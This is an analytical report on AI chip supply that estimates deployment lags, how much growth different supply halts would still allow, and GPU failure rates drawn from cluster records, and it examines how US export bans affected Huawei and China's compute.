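The technology writer Ed Zitron makes the most forceful argument for a long lag. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), he argues that more than $200 billion of GPUs are in warehouses, and that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by cloud companies that "take years to install its GPUs".

Much of the evidence that sold chips are not yet running concerns Microsoft. Zitron, working with the Guardian, obtained data from a source showing that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips, mostly H100s and H200s. He values them at around $50 billion and puts their capacity at about 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg then reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity were centred on AI chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also spoken of chips "sitting in inventory" that the company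 can't plug in.

Nadella's remark is good evidence that some chips wait for power. The gigawatt figures are weaker evidence, because a data centre can be full of ordinary cloud servers without any GPUs being in storage. Estimating how many chips Microsoft has in storage would require knowing both how many it has bought and how many it is using. When the data came out, Zitron could not verify whether the 2.2 million included chips set aside for OpenAI.

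Buyers' balance sheets often show an item called "construction in progress", which can set a rough upper limit on the uninstalled chips a company owns. Nobody can work out the number of idle GPUs from it without a breakdown, because it covers all money spent on assets that are not yet ready for use and that the owner has not started to depreciate. That could include GPUs in a warehouse, but also a half-built hall, a transformer, or a rack that engineers are still testing. During a building boom, the item grows even if every chip goes straight into service.

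The $200 billion equals a little over eight months of Nvidia's compute hardware sales at the pace of the quarter that ended in July 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter was about $89 billion, and roughly four fifths of such revenue pays for compute hardware. A lag of eight months is somewhat longer than the six months at the slow end of Epoch AI's range.

A typical lag of years between sale and operation is not credible. If chips took two years to install, the chips running at the end of 2025 would have been those sold by the end of 2023, about 1.6 million H100e worldwide. OpenAI alone disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 and its share of other equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so even if OpenAI had used all of that capacity for H100s, it would have had 1.3 million of them. That would leave 0.3 million H100e for everyone else, but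 xAI's two Colossus sites alone held about 550,000.

A one-year lag is also hard to believe. It would mean 6.9 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading developers had about 6.1 million of them, which would leave less than a million for Google's cloud customers, Meta's advertising systems, all of China and thousands of other users.

Zitron is probably right that a great many GPUs are waiting to be used, though he is probably wrong about how long most of them wait. If his $200 billion figure were correct, a supply halt would be less effective. Fewer chips would be running today than Epoch AI thinks, but growth would continue for longer after deliveries stopped because stored chips would still be going into new data centres.

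### How many months of growth each halt would leave

After a halt, the number of running chips goes on growing just as it would have done anyway until the chips beyond the blocked link run out. The delay is the time that a chip needs to get from that link to its first day of work:

*months of growth left = production time still to go + deployment lag*

For a halt at the fab, that is about 16 weeks plus one quarter, or roughly seven months. The estimates below are for a halt at the end of September 2026, with about 33 million H100e running and a lag of one quarter. The ranges for the fab and for memory or packaging use lags of half a quarter and two quarters.

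| Where the halt falls | Months of growth left | H100e still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Fab: no more dies leave the factory | About 7 (5 to 10) | 20–23 million |
| Memory or packaging | About 5 (3 to 8) | About 15 million, plus any that stored memory allows |
| Border: every exporting country stops shipments | Under 1 to 3, longer where power is short | Up to 9 million |
| Data-centre door: no new installations | None | Almost none |

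A halt at the fab would therefore let the running stock grow by another 60 to 70%. It would allow even more growth if the order banned only new wafers, because the fab could finish those already partway through its hundreds of production steps.

A border halt works faster because it holds back chips that are still on the maker's side of the border. In early 2025 the United States began requiring a license for Nvidia to export its H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer expected to use, according to Game Industry Library. Chips already in China were unaffected. The estimate in the table assumes that every exporter closes its border at once. Even then, the halt would not stop chips made and assembled in the country where they will run. If only one country's imports are blocked, makers can sell many of the held-back chips elsewhere, so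 the world's stock may keep growing at almost the same rate.

These times are for a typical chip, and some chips would take longer. A server waiting for a grid connection might not start up until a year or more after the halt. But a halt would also relieve the shortage of space, because builders would keep finishing data centres planned for chips that would no longer arrive, and owners could move the waiting chips into them. Nvidia alone has data-centre leases that it expects to begin between late 2026 and its 2033 financial year.

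A halt on installing chips in data centres stops growth at once, but inspectors would have to enforce it at every site, including sites they haven't found. It also leaves the uninstalled chips intact. If production and sales continued, roughly another 10 million H100e would go into storage each quarter, and owners with powered buildings could start installing them as soon as the halt ended.

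## How long accelerators last: failure records from large clusters

Under a supply halt, the stock of chips can only shrink once the last delivered chips are running. How fast it shrinks depends on the retirement rate, the share of running chips lost each year to failure or withdrawal from use. Published figures for GPUs imply rates from under 2% to about 30% a year, largely because they count very different events as "failures". A rate of around 6% fits the records best.

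### Errors, faults and dead chips

A failure can cost a GPU's owner one crashed job, a day of downtime or the whole chip.

| Event | Example | Remedy | Effect on the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient error | Two bits flip in memory and a job crashes | Restart the job | None |
| Repairable fault | The GPU stops answering, or a connector works loose | Reset, reboot or new part | Chip idle for hours or weeks |
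| Permanent loss | A part on the card burns out and nobody can mend it | A new chip | One chip fewer |

A retirement rate should count only permanent losses, but most published counts include all three. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) uses 855 days of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois machine with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. It focuses on the 848 A40s and A100s because the H100s were still in early deployment and mostly idle. The A40s and A100s logged 63,253 errors, or about 32 per GPU per year. Most of these errors cannot have been permanent losses, because Delta would then have had to replace all 848 GPUs about every twelve days.

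One faulty GPU produced 99% of the most common type of error. The serious memory faults affected at most ten GPUs, which engineers probably replaced. Ten out of 848 is 1.2% in a little over two years, or about 0.5% a year, though this excludes any GPUs replaced for other reasons.

Repairable faults caused much more disruption. When the small control processor on a GPU hung, engineers had to reboot the whole server, which in one case took 23 hours. The average server was available 99.5% of the time. Cui and colleagues simulated larger machines with the same reliability and found they would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to keep big jobs running. That spare capacity covers for servers that are down at any given moment, so it is not an annual chip failure rate.

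Meta's 2024 study of its research clusters, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, also reports failure rates that are easy to mistake for retirement rates. Over 11 months, the larger cluster, with about 16,000 A100s, had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days, and the smaller one, with about 8,000, had 2.3. With eight GPUs in each server, this comes to 0.30 and 0.11 failures per GPU per year. These failures interrupted jobs, but most of the servers returned to service, so the first figure does not mean that Meta lost 30% of its chips annually. Meta's engineers also found a small group of "lemon" servers that failed repeatedly, much like Delta's one bad GPU.

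Figures for H100s are scarcer. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their high-bandwidth memory in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would fail per year if no chip failed twice. The share permanently lost must have been lower, since some faulty GPUs would have needed only a reset or repair.

The rate was higher still on a smaller cluster. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites one to two failures a week among the 384 A100s that trained the language model BLOOM, equivalent to 14 to 27% of the chips per year. The paper treats hardware failure as a minor cost because Nvidia covers defects under warranty and presumably repairs or replaces faulty GPUs quickly. During a supply halt, Nvidia might not have replacement GPUs to send.

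### From a survival curve to a yearly rate

A survival curve plots the share of chips still working against their age. It starts at 100% and falls as chips die. Statisticians also use the hazard, which Min, Wang and Chen (2026), in *SSH-Net*, define as the rate at which units that have survived so far fail in the next instant. Where the hazard is high, the curve drops steeply. The average yearly rate between any two ages is:

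*annual rate = 1 − (share working at the later age ÷ share working at the earlier age)^(1 ÷ years between)*

If 95% of chips still work after three years, for example, the rate is 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or 1.7% a year.

Failure records usually end while most of the chips are still running, and leaving out these survivors makes chips look much less durable than they are. Suppose a laboratory installs 100 chips, and six years later 20 have failed, at an average age of three years, while 80 still work. Together the chips have run for 540 chip-years (80 × 6 + 20 × 3) with 20 failures, a rate of 3.7% a year. Counting only the chips that failed would give 20 failures in 60 chip-years, or about a third a year.

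### Titan's 18,688 GPUs

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs from late 2012 to August 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analyses more than 100,000 years of combined running time from those GPUs. Few public records of GPU failure cover so much of a machine's life.

The laboratory had to rework Titan's GPUs three times, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of their circuit boards. Early on, the connectors between the processors and GPUs had too much gold on them, which made the solder crack, according to Oak Ridge Today. The circuit-board problem was more serious. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, by Wang, Oral and colleagues, attributes it mainly to a resistor without protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on the resistor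 until it broke the circuit and permanently disabled the GPU. Leaving GPUs switched on but idle would not have prevented this.

*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) describes how the failures developed. The table converts its figures to annual rates.

| Period | Failures | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| First two years or so | 1 every 7 days | 0.3% |
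| Peak of the problem, 2016 | 12 nodes a day | 23% |
| After mass replacement, 9,188 older GPUs | 5 a day | 20% |
| After mass replacement, 9,500 newer GPUs | 1 a day | 4% |

The last two rows come from a simplified example that Zimmer and colleagues used to plan job scheduling, and their rates include errors that did not permanently disable a GPU. The rate for the newer GPUs is probably well above the rate at which they were actually lost, because *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that only a few of them ever failed.

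The first row is the most worrying for estimating how long today's chips will last. For more than two years, Titan's GPUs did better than their operators had projected, and then the defect appeared. By the sales estimates, more than four fifths of the computing power sold up to September 2026 was less than two years old, so a slow-developing defect in a Blackwell component could be in millions of working chips without anyone knowing.

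Heat also shortened the GPUs' lives. Each of Titan's cabinets held three cages of GPUs stacked above a cooling unit, so the top cage was the hottest (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*). Min, Hong and colleagues found that GPUs in the lower two cages lasted longer than those in the top one. GPUs near a wall of the room also tended to fail sooner, perhaps because heat escaped less easily there.

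*Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) examines Titan's replacement records after removing episodes caused by manufacturing defects and mass refreshes. Operators were still more likely to replace older GPUs, and the effect of age was three times as strong in the hottest cages as in the coolest. This suggests that owners facing a halt could make their chips last longer by cooling them better, or by running them more slowly and losing some computing power.

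The same analysis found that operators were more likely to replace a GPU if they had replaced another in its cage the month before. They may have found it convenient to replace both while they were working on the cage. If so, replacement records overstate how many GPUs were beyond use, and owners who couldn't buy new ones would keep some of those GPUs running.

### Did Titan lose 30% of its GPUs a year, or under 2%?

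Published loss rates based on the Titan data differ widely. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses the data to assume an average time to failure of 2.8 years, which corresponds to losing 30% of GPUs a year. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads one of Titan's survival curves as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest cage survived for three years, a loss of under 2% a year.

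The 30% rate can't be right for the machine as a whole. If GPUs had lasted 2.8 years on average, 100,000 years of running time would have produced about 36,000 failures. By most accounts, Titan used a little over 30,000 GPUs in its whole life, including replacements. Min, Hong and colleagues count 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. The other 15,099 had not failed when the records ended. The 2.8 years is most likely the average age at failure of only the GPUs that failed, which would be the same error as in the example of the 100 chips.

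Dividing 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a failure rate of about 4% a year. The newer GPUs account for perhaps 30,000 of those GPU-years and hardly any of the failures, so the rate for the older ones was closer to 6%.

Even 6% may be too low for the older GPUs. The laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, many of them before they failed, choosing those most likely to fail according to Nvidia's statistical model. The records count a GPU removed early as one that had not failed, though it might have failed a month later. If all 9,500 are counted as failures, Titan lost half its GPUs in four and a half years, or about 15% a year. That rate is an upper limit, and it applies to GPUs with a known manufacturing defect.

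Goedecke's 95% is a fair reading for the best third of the machine, but it covers a period that ends just before the worst one, because the older GPUs failed most often at around three and a half years. He reads six-year survival in the coolest cage as above 90% for GPUs in the best positions and just over 60% for those in the worst, which means losses of about 2% and 8% a year. The early removals may make survival look better than it was here too, although Goedecke says Ostrouchov and colleagues tried to account for them.

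### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

Many people came to believe in a much shorter lifetime after Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported that data-centre GPUs might last only one to three years. Goedecke traced the claim to a post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, which quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google who thought that under constant heavy use "the lifespan will be three years at most". Goedecke suspects that the quotation came from Tegus, which pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions, and argues that this rewards people for sounding certain.

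The architect may well have known Google's data centres but gave no failure counts, and the account conflicts with Google's public statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization". The chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server, more than five years after Nvidia began making the chip.

These statements rule out three years as a maximum, but they don't give a retirement rate. Google could still be running some eight-year-old TPUs after losing half of the original batch. AWS could keep every A100 server in service by replacing its GPUs, and Goedecke notes that AWS may have unused A100s to do this with. He also mentions an anonymous forum user whose university cluster lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. That would be under 4% a year, but it is one person's recollection.

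Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, offers better evidence of what operators plan for. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that Jean Zay's GPUs do intensive work for five to six years, during which they are busy 85 to 94% of the time, and then do lighter work for several more years. The paper therefore spreads the environmental impact of making the centre's 1,456 H100s over ten years. The H100s arrived only in 2024, so for them ten years is still a plan. But the practice shows that a public operator with limited money expects GPUs to stay useful for about three times as long as the anonymous architect thought possible, even after years of near-constant work.

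Operators also retire working chips when newer ones can do more computation with the same electricity, which is why Oak Ridge replaced Titan with Summit. A halt would largely remove that reason, since no new generation would be available to replace them.

### When no replacements come

All of these records come from operators who could usually get a new part. Titan came closest to a real shortage. By the time its GPUs were failing in large numbers, Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, so the laboratory could replace only about half of them. It started with the GPUs that Nvidia's model predicted would fail next, and at the height of the problem those predictions were correct more than 90% of the time. The laboratory then changed its scheduling so that the largest jobs ran on reliable GPUs and small jobs ran on the rest. In simulations, this gave large jobs a third more hours on reliable GPUs.

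Owners in a worldwide halt would probably ration their chips in the same way, but without the new cards that Titan eventually received. They would use up their spares first. A cluster that holds 5% of its chips in reserve and loses 6% a year would run out of spares in ten months.

After that, they would take parts from broken machines. Suppose 5% of the GPUs in a data centre have failed at random and each server holds eight. Only about 66% of the servers (0.95⁸) would still have all eight working. If technicians move good GPUs out of damaged servers, they can fill 95% of the servers again and keep the empty ones for parts. If they could not do this, the data centre would lose about a third of its capacity for jobs that need complete servers, even though only 5% of its GPUs had failed.

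Repair would also become worthwhile for faults that owners now solve with a new card. The defect on Titan was in a resistor, and the GPU chip beside it was sound, but the laboratory replaced the whole module because the part was hard to repair. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China, where American rules block sales of Nvidia's best chips, specialised in repairing H100s and A100s. One in Shenzhen said that it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. Typical prices ran from 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, a small fraction of the cost of a replacement. These companies can't make new dies or memory, however, and they probably get some of their parts from other dead cards.

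Accelerators also depend on other equipment that can fail, including fans, power supplies, cables, network switches and storage. Delta had eight system-wide outages during the study, and GPUs caused none of them. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. Jean Zay's operators expect storage to last nine years with reconditioning, cooling equipment to last 20 years and power equipment to last 25.

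Whether these parts remain available depends on the cause of the halt. An agreement that banned only accelerators would still let factories make fans and cables, and most of these parts are far easier to manufacture than an advanced chip. A war that closed Taiwan's ports would interrupt supplies of many electronics besides accelerators. Working accelerators might then sit idle because their owners couldn't buy a power supply or a network switch.

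### A range of retirement rates

Epoch AI made its own estimate in February 2025. It reckoned that failures had removed 7% of all the Nvidia computing power installed by then, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. These are shares of everything ever installed, most of which was new, so they need converting before anyone can use them for a halt. If sales and the stock grow at a steady rate *g* and chips fail at a steady rate *r*, then:

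*share lost so far = r ÷ (r + g)*

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's installed computing power was growing about 2.3-fold a year, so *g* is ln 2.3, or about 0.83. A loss of 7% then implies that about 6% of chips fail each year, and a loss of 27% implies about 27%. The pessimistic rate of 27%, like GATE's 30%, is hard to believe because no large cluster on record has permanently lost chips that fast for more than a short period.

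The rates below are for a halt in which nobody can buy new accelerators but owners can still get most other parts.

| Case | Retired each year | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | Losses in Titan's coolest cage over three years, and the few GPUs with serious memory faults on Delta |
| Middle | 6% | Recorded failures of Titan's older GPUs, and Epoch AI's main estimate converted to a yearly rate |
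| High | 20% | Titan's older GPUs after the defect appeared, and BLOOM's A100s if nobody had repaired or replaced them |

The low rate requires good cooling, skilled repair and no widespread defect. It is plausible for the first years of a halt, when most chips would still be young, but optimistic for a whole decade. The middle rate is the best single estimate. It includes much of the damage from Titan's bad resistor, which makes it somewhat pessimistic for a sound chip. But today's accelerators draw several times as much power as Titan's GPUs did, and no one has run large numbers of them to the end of their lives. The middle rate of 6% is also consistent with the 9% of H100s that had faults during Llama 3's training, if owners could return about a third of those chips to service.

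If 6% of chips failed each year, nearly three quarters of a batch would still work after five years, compared with a third at 20%. Losses would stay at 20% only if several major products had defects at once or repair and maintenance collapsed. But Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the world's AI computing power from a handful of designs, so one bad component could push losses towards 20% for a year or two, as it did on Titan.

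## What happened when chip supply was cut off: Huawei, China and Russia

The United States has cut off chip supplies to Huawei, China and Russia, though no government has ever stopped deliveries of accelerators to the whole world. These cases show how much buyers stockpiled when they saw a ban coming, how long the stockpiles lasted and what the buyers used afterwards.

### Huawei's phones and base stations

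Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, had more than a year's warning before its chip deliveries ended on 15 September 2020. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in May 2019, which restricted what American firms could sell it. On 15 May 2020 a second rule barred chip factories anywhere from using American technology to make Huawei's own designs, though they had 120 days to deliver chips already in production. In August the government extended the ban to supplying Huawei with chips designed by other firms.

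Analysts told the South China Morning Post that Huawei's priority was to stock up during the 120 days, as it had after the 2019 blacklisting. Near the deadline, its chip subsidiary chartered a cargo plane to fetch phone processors from Taiwan, according to Pandaily's *Huawei Stockpiling Chip Inventories Before US Ban Takes Effect on Sept. 15*. But Huawei had started some of its most useful buying much earlier, so its preparation time was closer to sixteen months than to four. TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020) reports that TSMC began raising output of Tiangang, the main chip in Huawei's 5G base stations, in late 2019 and shipped more than two million of them before the cut-off.

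Huawei's stockpile of phone processors was small compared with its needs. It had about 10 million Kirin 9000s, its best phone processor, which one telecoms expert cited by Counterpoint Research expected to last about half a year. Huawei had at one point made over 250 million phones a year, the analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2020). At that pace, 10 million processors would last about two weeks. Counterpoint's Peter Richardson said Huawei could make even 10 million phones only if it had all the other parts it needed.

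Huawei's base station business did better than its phone business. Caixin's *Despite U.S. Chokehold, Huawei Has Enough Chips, Chairman Says* (2020) quotes the company calling its inventory for communications equipment "sufficient", and Huawei told Chinese carriers that it could support construction in 2021 and beyond, according to Arise News. A Gartner analyst had told Caixin (2020) that June that storing chips makes more sense for base stations than for phones because carriers replace base stations less often than people replace phones.

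Huawei's sales followed the two stockpiles. Fortune (2021) reports that consumer revenue still grew by 3.3% in 2020, after growing by 45.1% the year before. It also reports that the rush to buy chips cut the company's cash flow by 61.5% to $5.4 billion. In 2021, consumer revenue fell by about half and carrier revenue by about 7%, according to Huawei's annual report. The shortage explains only part of the fall in consumer revenue, because Huawei had also sold Honor, its budget phone brand, in November 2020. Huawei filled some of the gap with older-generation 4G chips that Qualcomm had American licences to sell. In August 2023, almost three years after the cut-off, it launched a phone with an advanced processor from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

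Huawei's phone sales fell so fast because each phone sold used up a chip from its stockpile. A cloud company, by contrast, keeps its accelerators and sells what they compute. Under a halt, it would be more like a carrier whose base stations were already installed and kept carrying calls. Huawei's lost phone sales are therefore a better guide to what a halt would do to Nvidia than to what it would do to AI services.

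### Three bans on Nvidia's chips for China

Each time the United States banned the sale of a group of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies had already bought many of them. The purchase figures below are estimates from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies mostly on Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chips banned | Made public | Nvidia had to stop | China's purchases until then | H100e | Nvidia's next chip for China |
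|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100 | 31 August 2022 (formal rule 7 October) | 26 August 2022 | 198,000 A100s since 2020 | 62,000 | A800 and H800 |
| A800 and H800 | 17 October 2023 | 23 October 2023 | 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s | 155,000 | H20 |
| H20 | 15 April 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 1.5 million H20s | 224,000 | H200, from 2026 |

Buyers got almost no official notice. The US government twice told Nvidia to stop sales before the public knew, and in 2023 it brought forward a ban that was due to start 30 days after publication. Buyers who wanted to stockpile therefore had to guess what Washington would do next. The A100 count is the least certain of these estimates, because Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere and ChinaTalk had to guess how many went to China. Most of those A100s were also bought for ordinary use, long before anyone expected a ban.

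The 2022 ban hardly slowed China down. Nvidia's A800 and H800 had slower links between chips than the A100 and H100 but did arithmetic at roughly the same speed. In the year they were legal, Chinese customers bought about two and a half times as much computing power as in the previous two years combined. Epoch AI estimates that the two chips brought in around 20% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue.

Some of the stockpiling came too late. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. The ban that October made it illegal for Nvidia to deliver the 2024 orders. Chips that had already arrived kept working. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released its V3 model in December 2024, fourteen months after H800 sales had ended. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the number China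 had bought.

Sales of the H20 also surged before it was banned. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million in 2024 for over $12 billion, or some $1.1 billion a month. Between late January 2025 and the ban on 9 April, it sold another $4.6 billion, or about $1.9 billion a month. At Epoch AI's average price of $11,400, that is around 400,000 chips, equivalent to 60,000 H100e. Fear of a ban probably explains part of the increase, but DeepSeek's success that January had also raised demand for chips to run its models, and the sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

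The H100e count also understates the H20, which ChinaTalk considers arguably better than an H100 for inference because of its fast memory.

Including a few AMD chips, China legally bought about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half, about 218,000, arrived before the October 2023 ban, equal to roughly 14% of all the computing power sold worldwide by the end of that year. Over the next two years, China legally bought about 245,000 more, while the world added some 18 million. By the end of 2025, legal imports made up a little over 2% of the world total. The later bans severely slowed legal imports, and Chinese companies turned to other routes.

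### Stored dies and foreign memory

Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020 but still became China's largest maker of accelerators, partly by using components it was not supposed to be able to buy. By common estimates, TSMC made around three million dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators on orders from a proxy company before halting those deliveries in October 2024.

That was enough for nearly all the accelerators Huawei has sold since. An Ascend 910B contains one such die and a 910C contains two. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites estimates that Huawei had sold 600,000 910Bs and 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Those chips contain about 2.4 million dies. Some of TSMC's dies will have failed in packaging, and SMIC also makes Ascend dies, so the chips sold include dies from both companies. Still, Huawei was probably using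 its stock of TSMC dies well over a year after that stock stopped growing in late 2024.

Each Ascend chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had bought from South Korea. The United States banned sales of this memory to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had spent months stockpiling it. China's own production is still small, and Epoch AI identifies memory as the main limit on Huawei's output. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028.

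Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in output of around 200 to one for 2026. Yet *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap in total computing power at only about 25 to one. If the memory estimate covers only new supply, most of Huawei's accelerators this year must contain memory from its stockpile.

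New AI chips could therefore keep arriving after a halt at TSMC or the memory makers for longer than normal production times suggest. Dies already in production would last about 16 weeks, but a chip designer that saw the halt coming could have stockpiled many more.

### What domestic chips replaced

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese designers had sold about 904,000 H100e, roughly twice what China had legally imported. Huawei made about 700,000 of that. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head came next with 70,500, followed by Cambricon with 44,000, and Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin with around 26,000 each. The 90% range for the total is 560,000 to 1.1 million, partly because nobody outside these companies has checked the speed of many of the chips.

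Chinese chips are harder to use than their specifications suggest. Their software is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI, which expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still produced most of its output on Western hardware.

How far China could go with its own chips is disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's 25-to-one lead over Huawei. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold in a year and Huawei's grew a hundredfold, Huawei would produce more than Nvidia. The Council's doubt that Huawei can grow anywhere near that fast is more convincing.

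Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what substituting Chinese chips for foreign ones has produced so far. Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, estimated its power capacity from the cooling units on its roofs, then assumed that each building held the chips Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened. They estimate that 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are in operation there, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

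Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building opened in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The site now has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and provides 0.48 million H100e per gigawatt, less than half the average for the four large sites that Epoch AI's figures cover elsewhere. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency hurts Huawei less than it would hurt an American company waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 104,000 H100e in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, which would be a rise of about three quarters from today's level in eighteen months. Worldwide sales of computing power have been growing more than twice as fast.

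### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is one of the least certain parts of China's supply. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, about a third less than Epoch AI's 660,000. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate of 140,000 chips from CNAS, a Washington think tank, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumes that these were mostly H100s and H200s, since nobody would risk smuggling a chip that was legal or obsolete.

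For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation that drew each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times. The median was 312,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000. The median had been 240,000 before news emerged of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, and there may be other cases that haven't been discovered.

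Press reports allow a rough check of ChinaTalk's estimate. The Financial Times found that smugglers had brought in at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips during one quarter of 2025, with the B200 the most popular. That $1 billion would buy 27,000 chips, or 68,000 H100e, at the B200's legal price of about $37,000. Four such quarters would total about 270,000 H100e, close to ChinaTalk's median. But smugglers charge more than the legal price, so the same money probably bought fewer chips.

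ChinaTalk's two-year range of 193,500 to 1.35 million comes from adding the low estimates for each year and, separately, the high estimates. This would overstate the uncertainty if the errors in the two years were independent, because both would be unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. But the errors may well be related, since an undiscovered smuggling network could have operated in both years.

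### Rented chips and the rules of 2026

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100e abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than from any other source. Much of this was in South-East Asia, and the largest uncertainty was about a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through Oracle. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by The Information that the developer Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China. Those chips were vital in training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. Renting had become more popular after the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year earlier.

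Meanwhile the United States was allowing some direct sales again. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, with a 25% tariff on chips that passed through America, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Council on Foreign Relations had warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

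This time the Chinese government itself restricted H200 imports, even though Chinese companies wanted more of the chips. It wants the companies to rely less on American technology. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). They were equivalent to about 600,000 H100e, more than all of China's earlier legal imports of accelerators. Several large Chinese companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

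Two days later the US issued a rule to limit renting. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

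The rule came into force three days after the government filed it, which left little time to stock up. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". This threat gives the United States leverage over installed chips only if the operators want more chips. A worldwide halt would remove that leverage, because no operator would be receiving new chips.

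The effect on China could be large. An estimate published in October, before the rule, projected that Chinese companies' remote access would grow from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

### How much computing power China ended up with

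Official Chinese figures give computing capacity in exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) at 16-bit precision. One exaflop at that precision is equivalent to slightly more than 1,000 H100s.

| Date | Source of the figure | What it counts | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Chinese computing conference, 788 exaflops | Chips in China | 0.8 million |
| End of 2025 | Forecast by the research firm IDC, 1,037 exaflops | Chips in China | 1.0 million |
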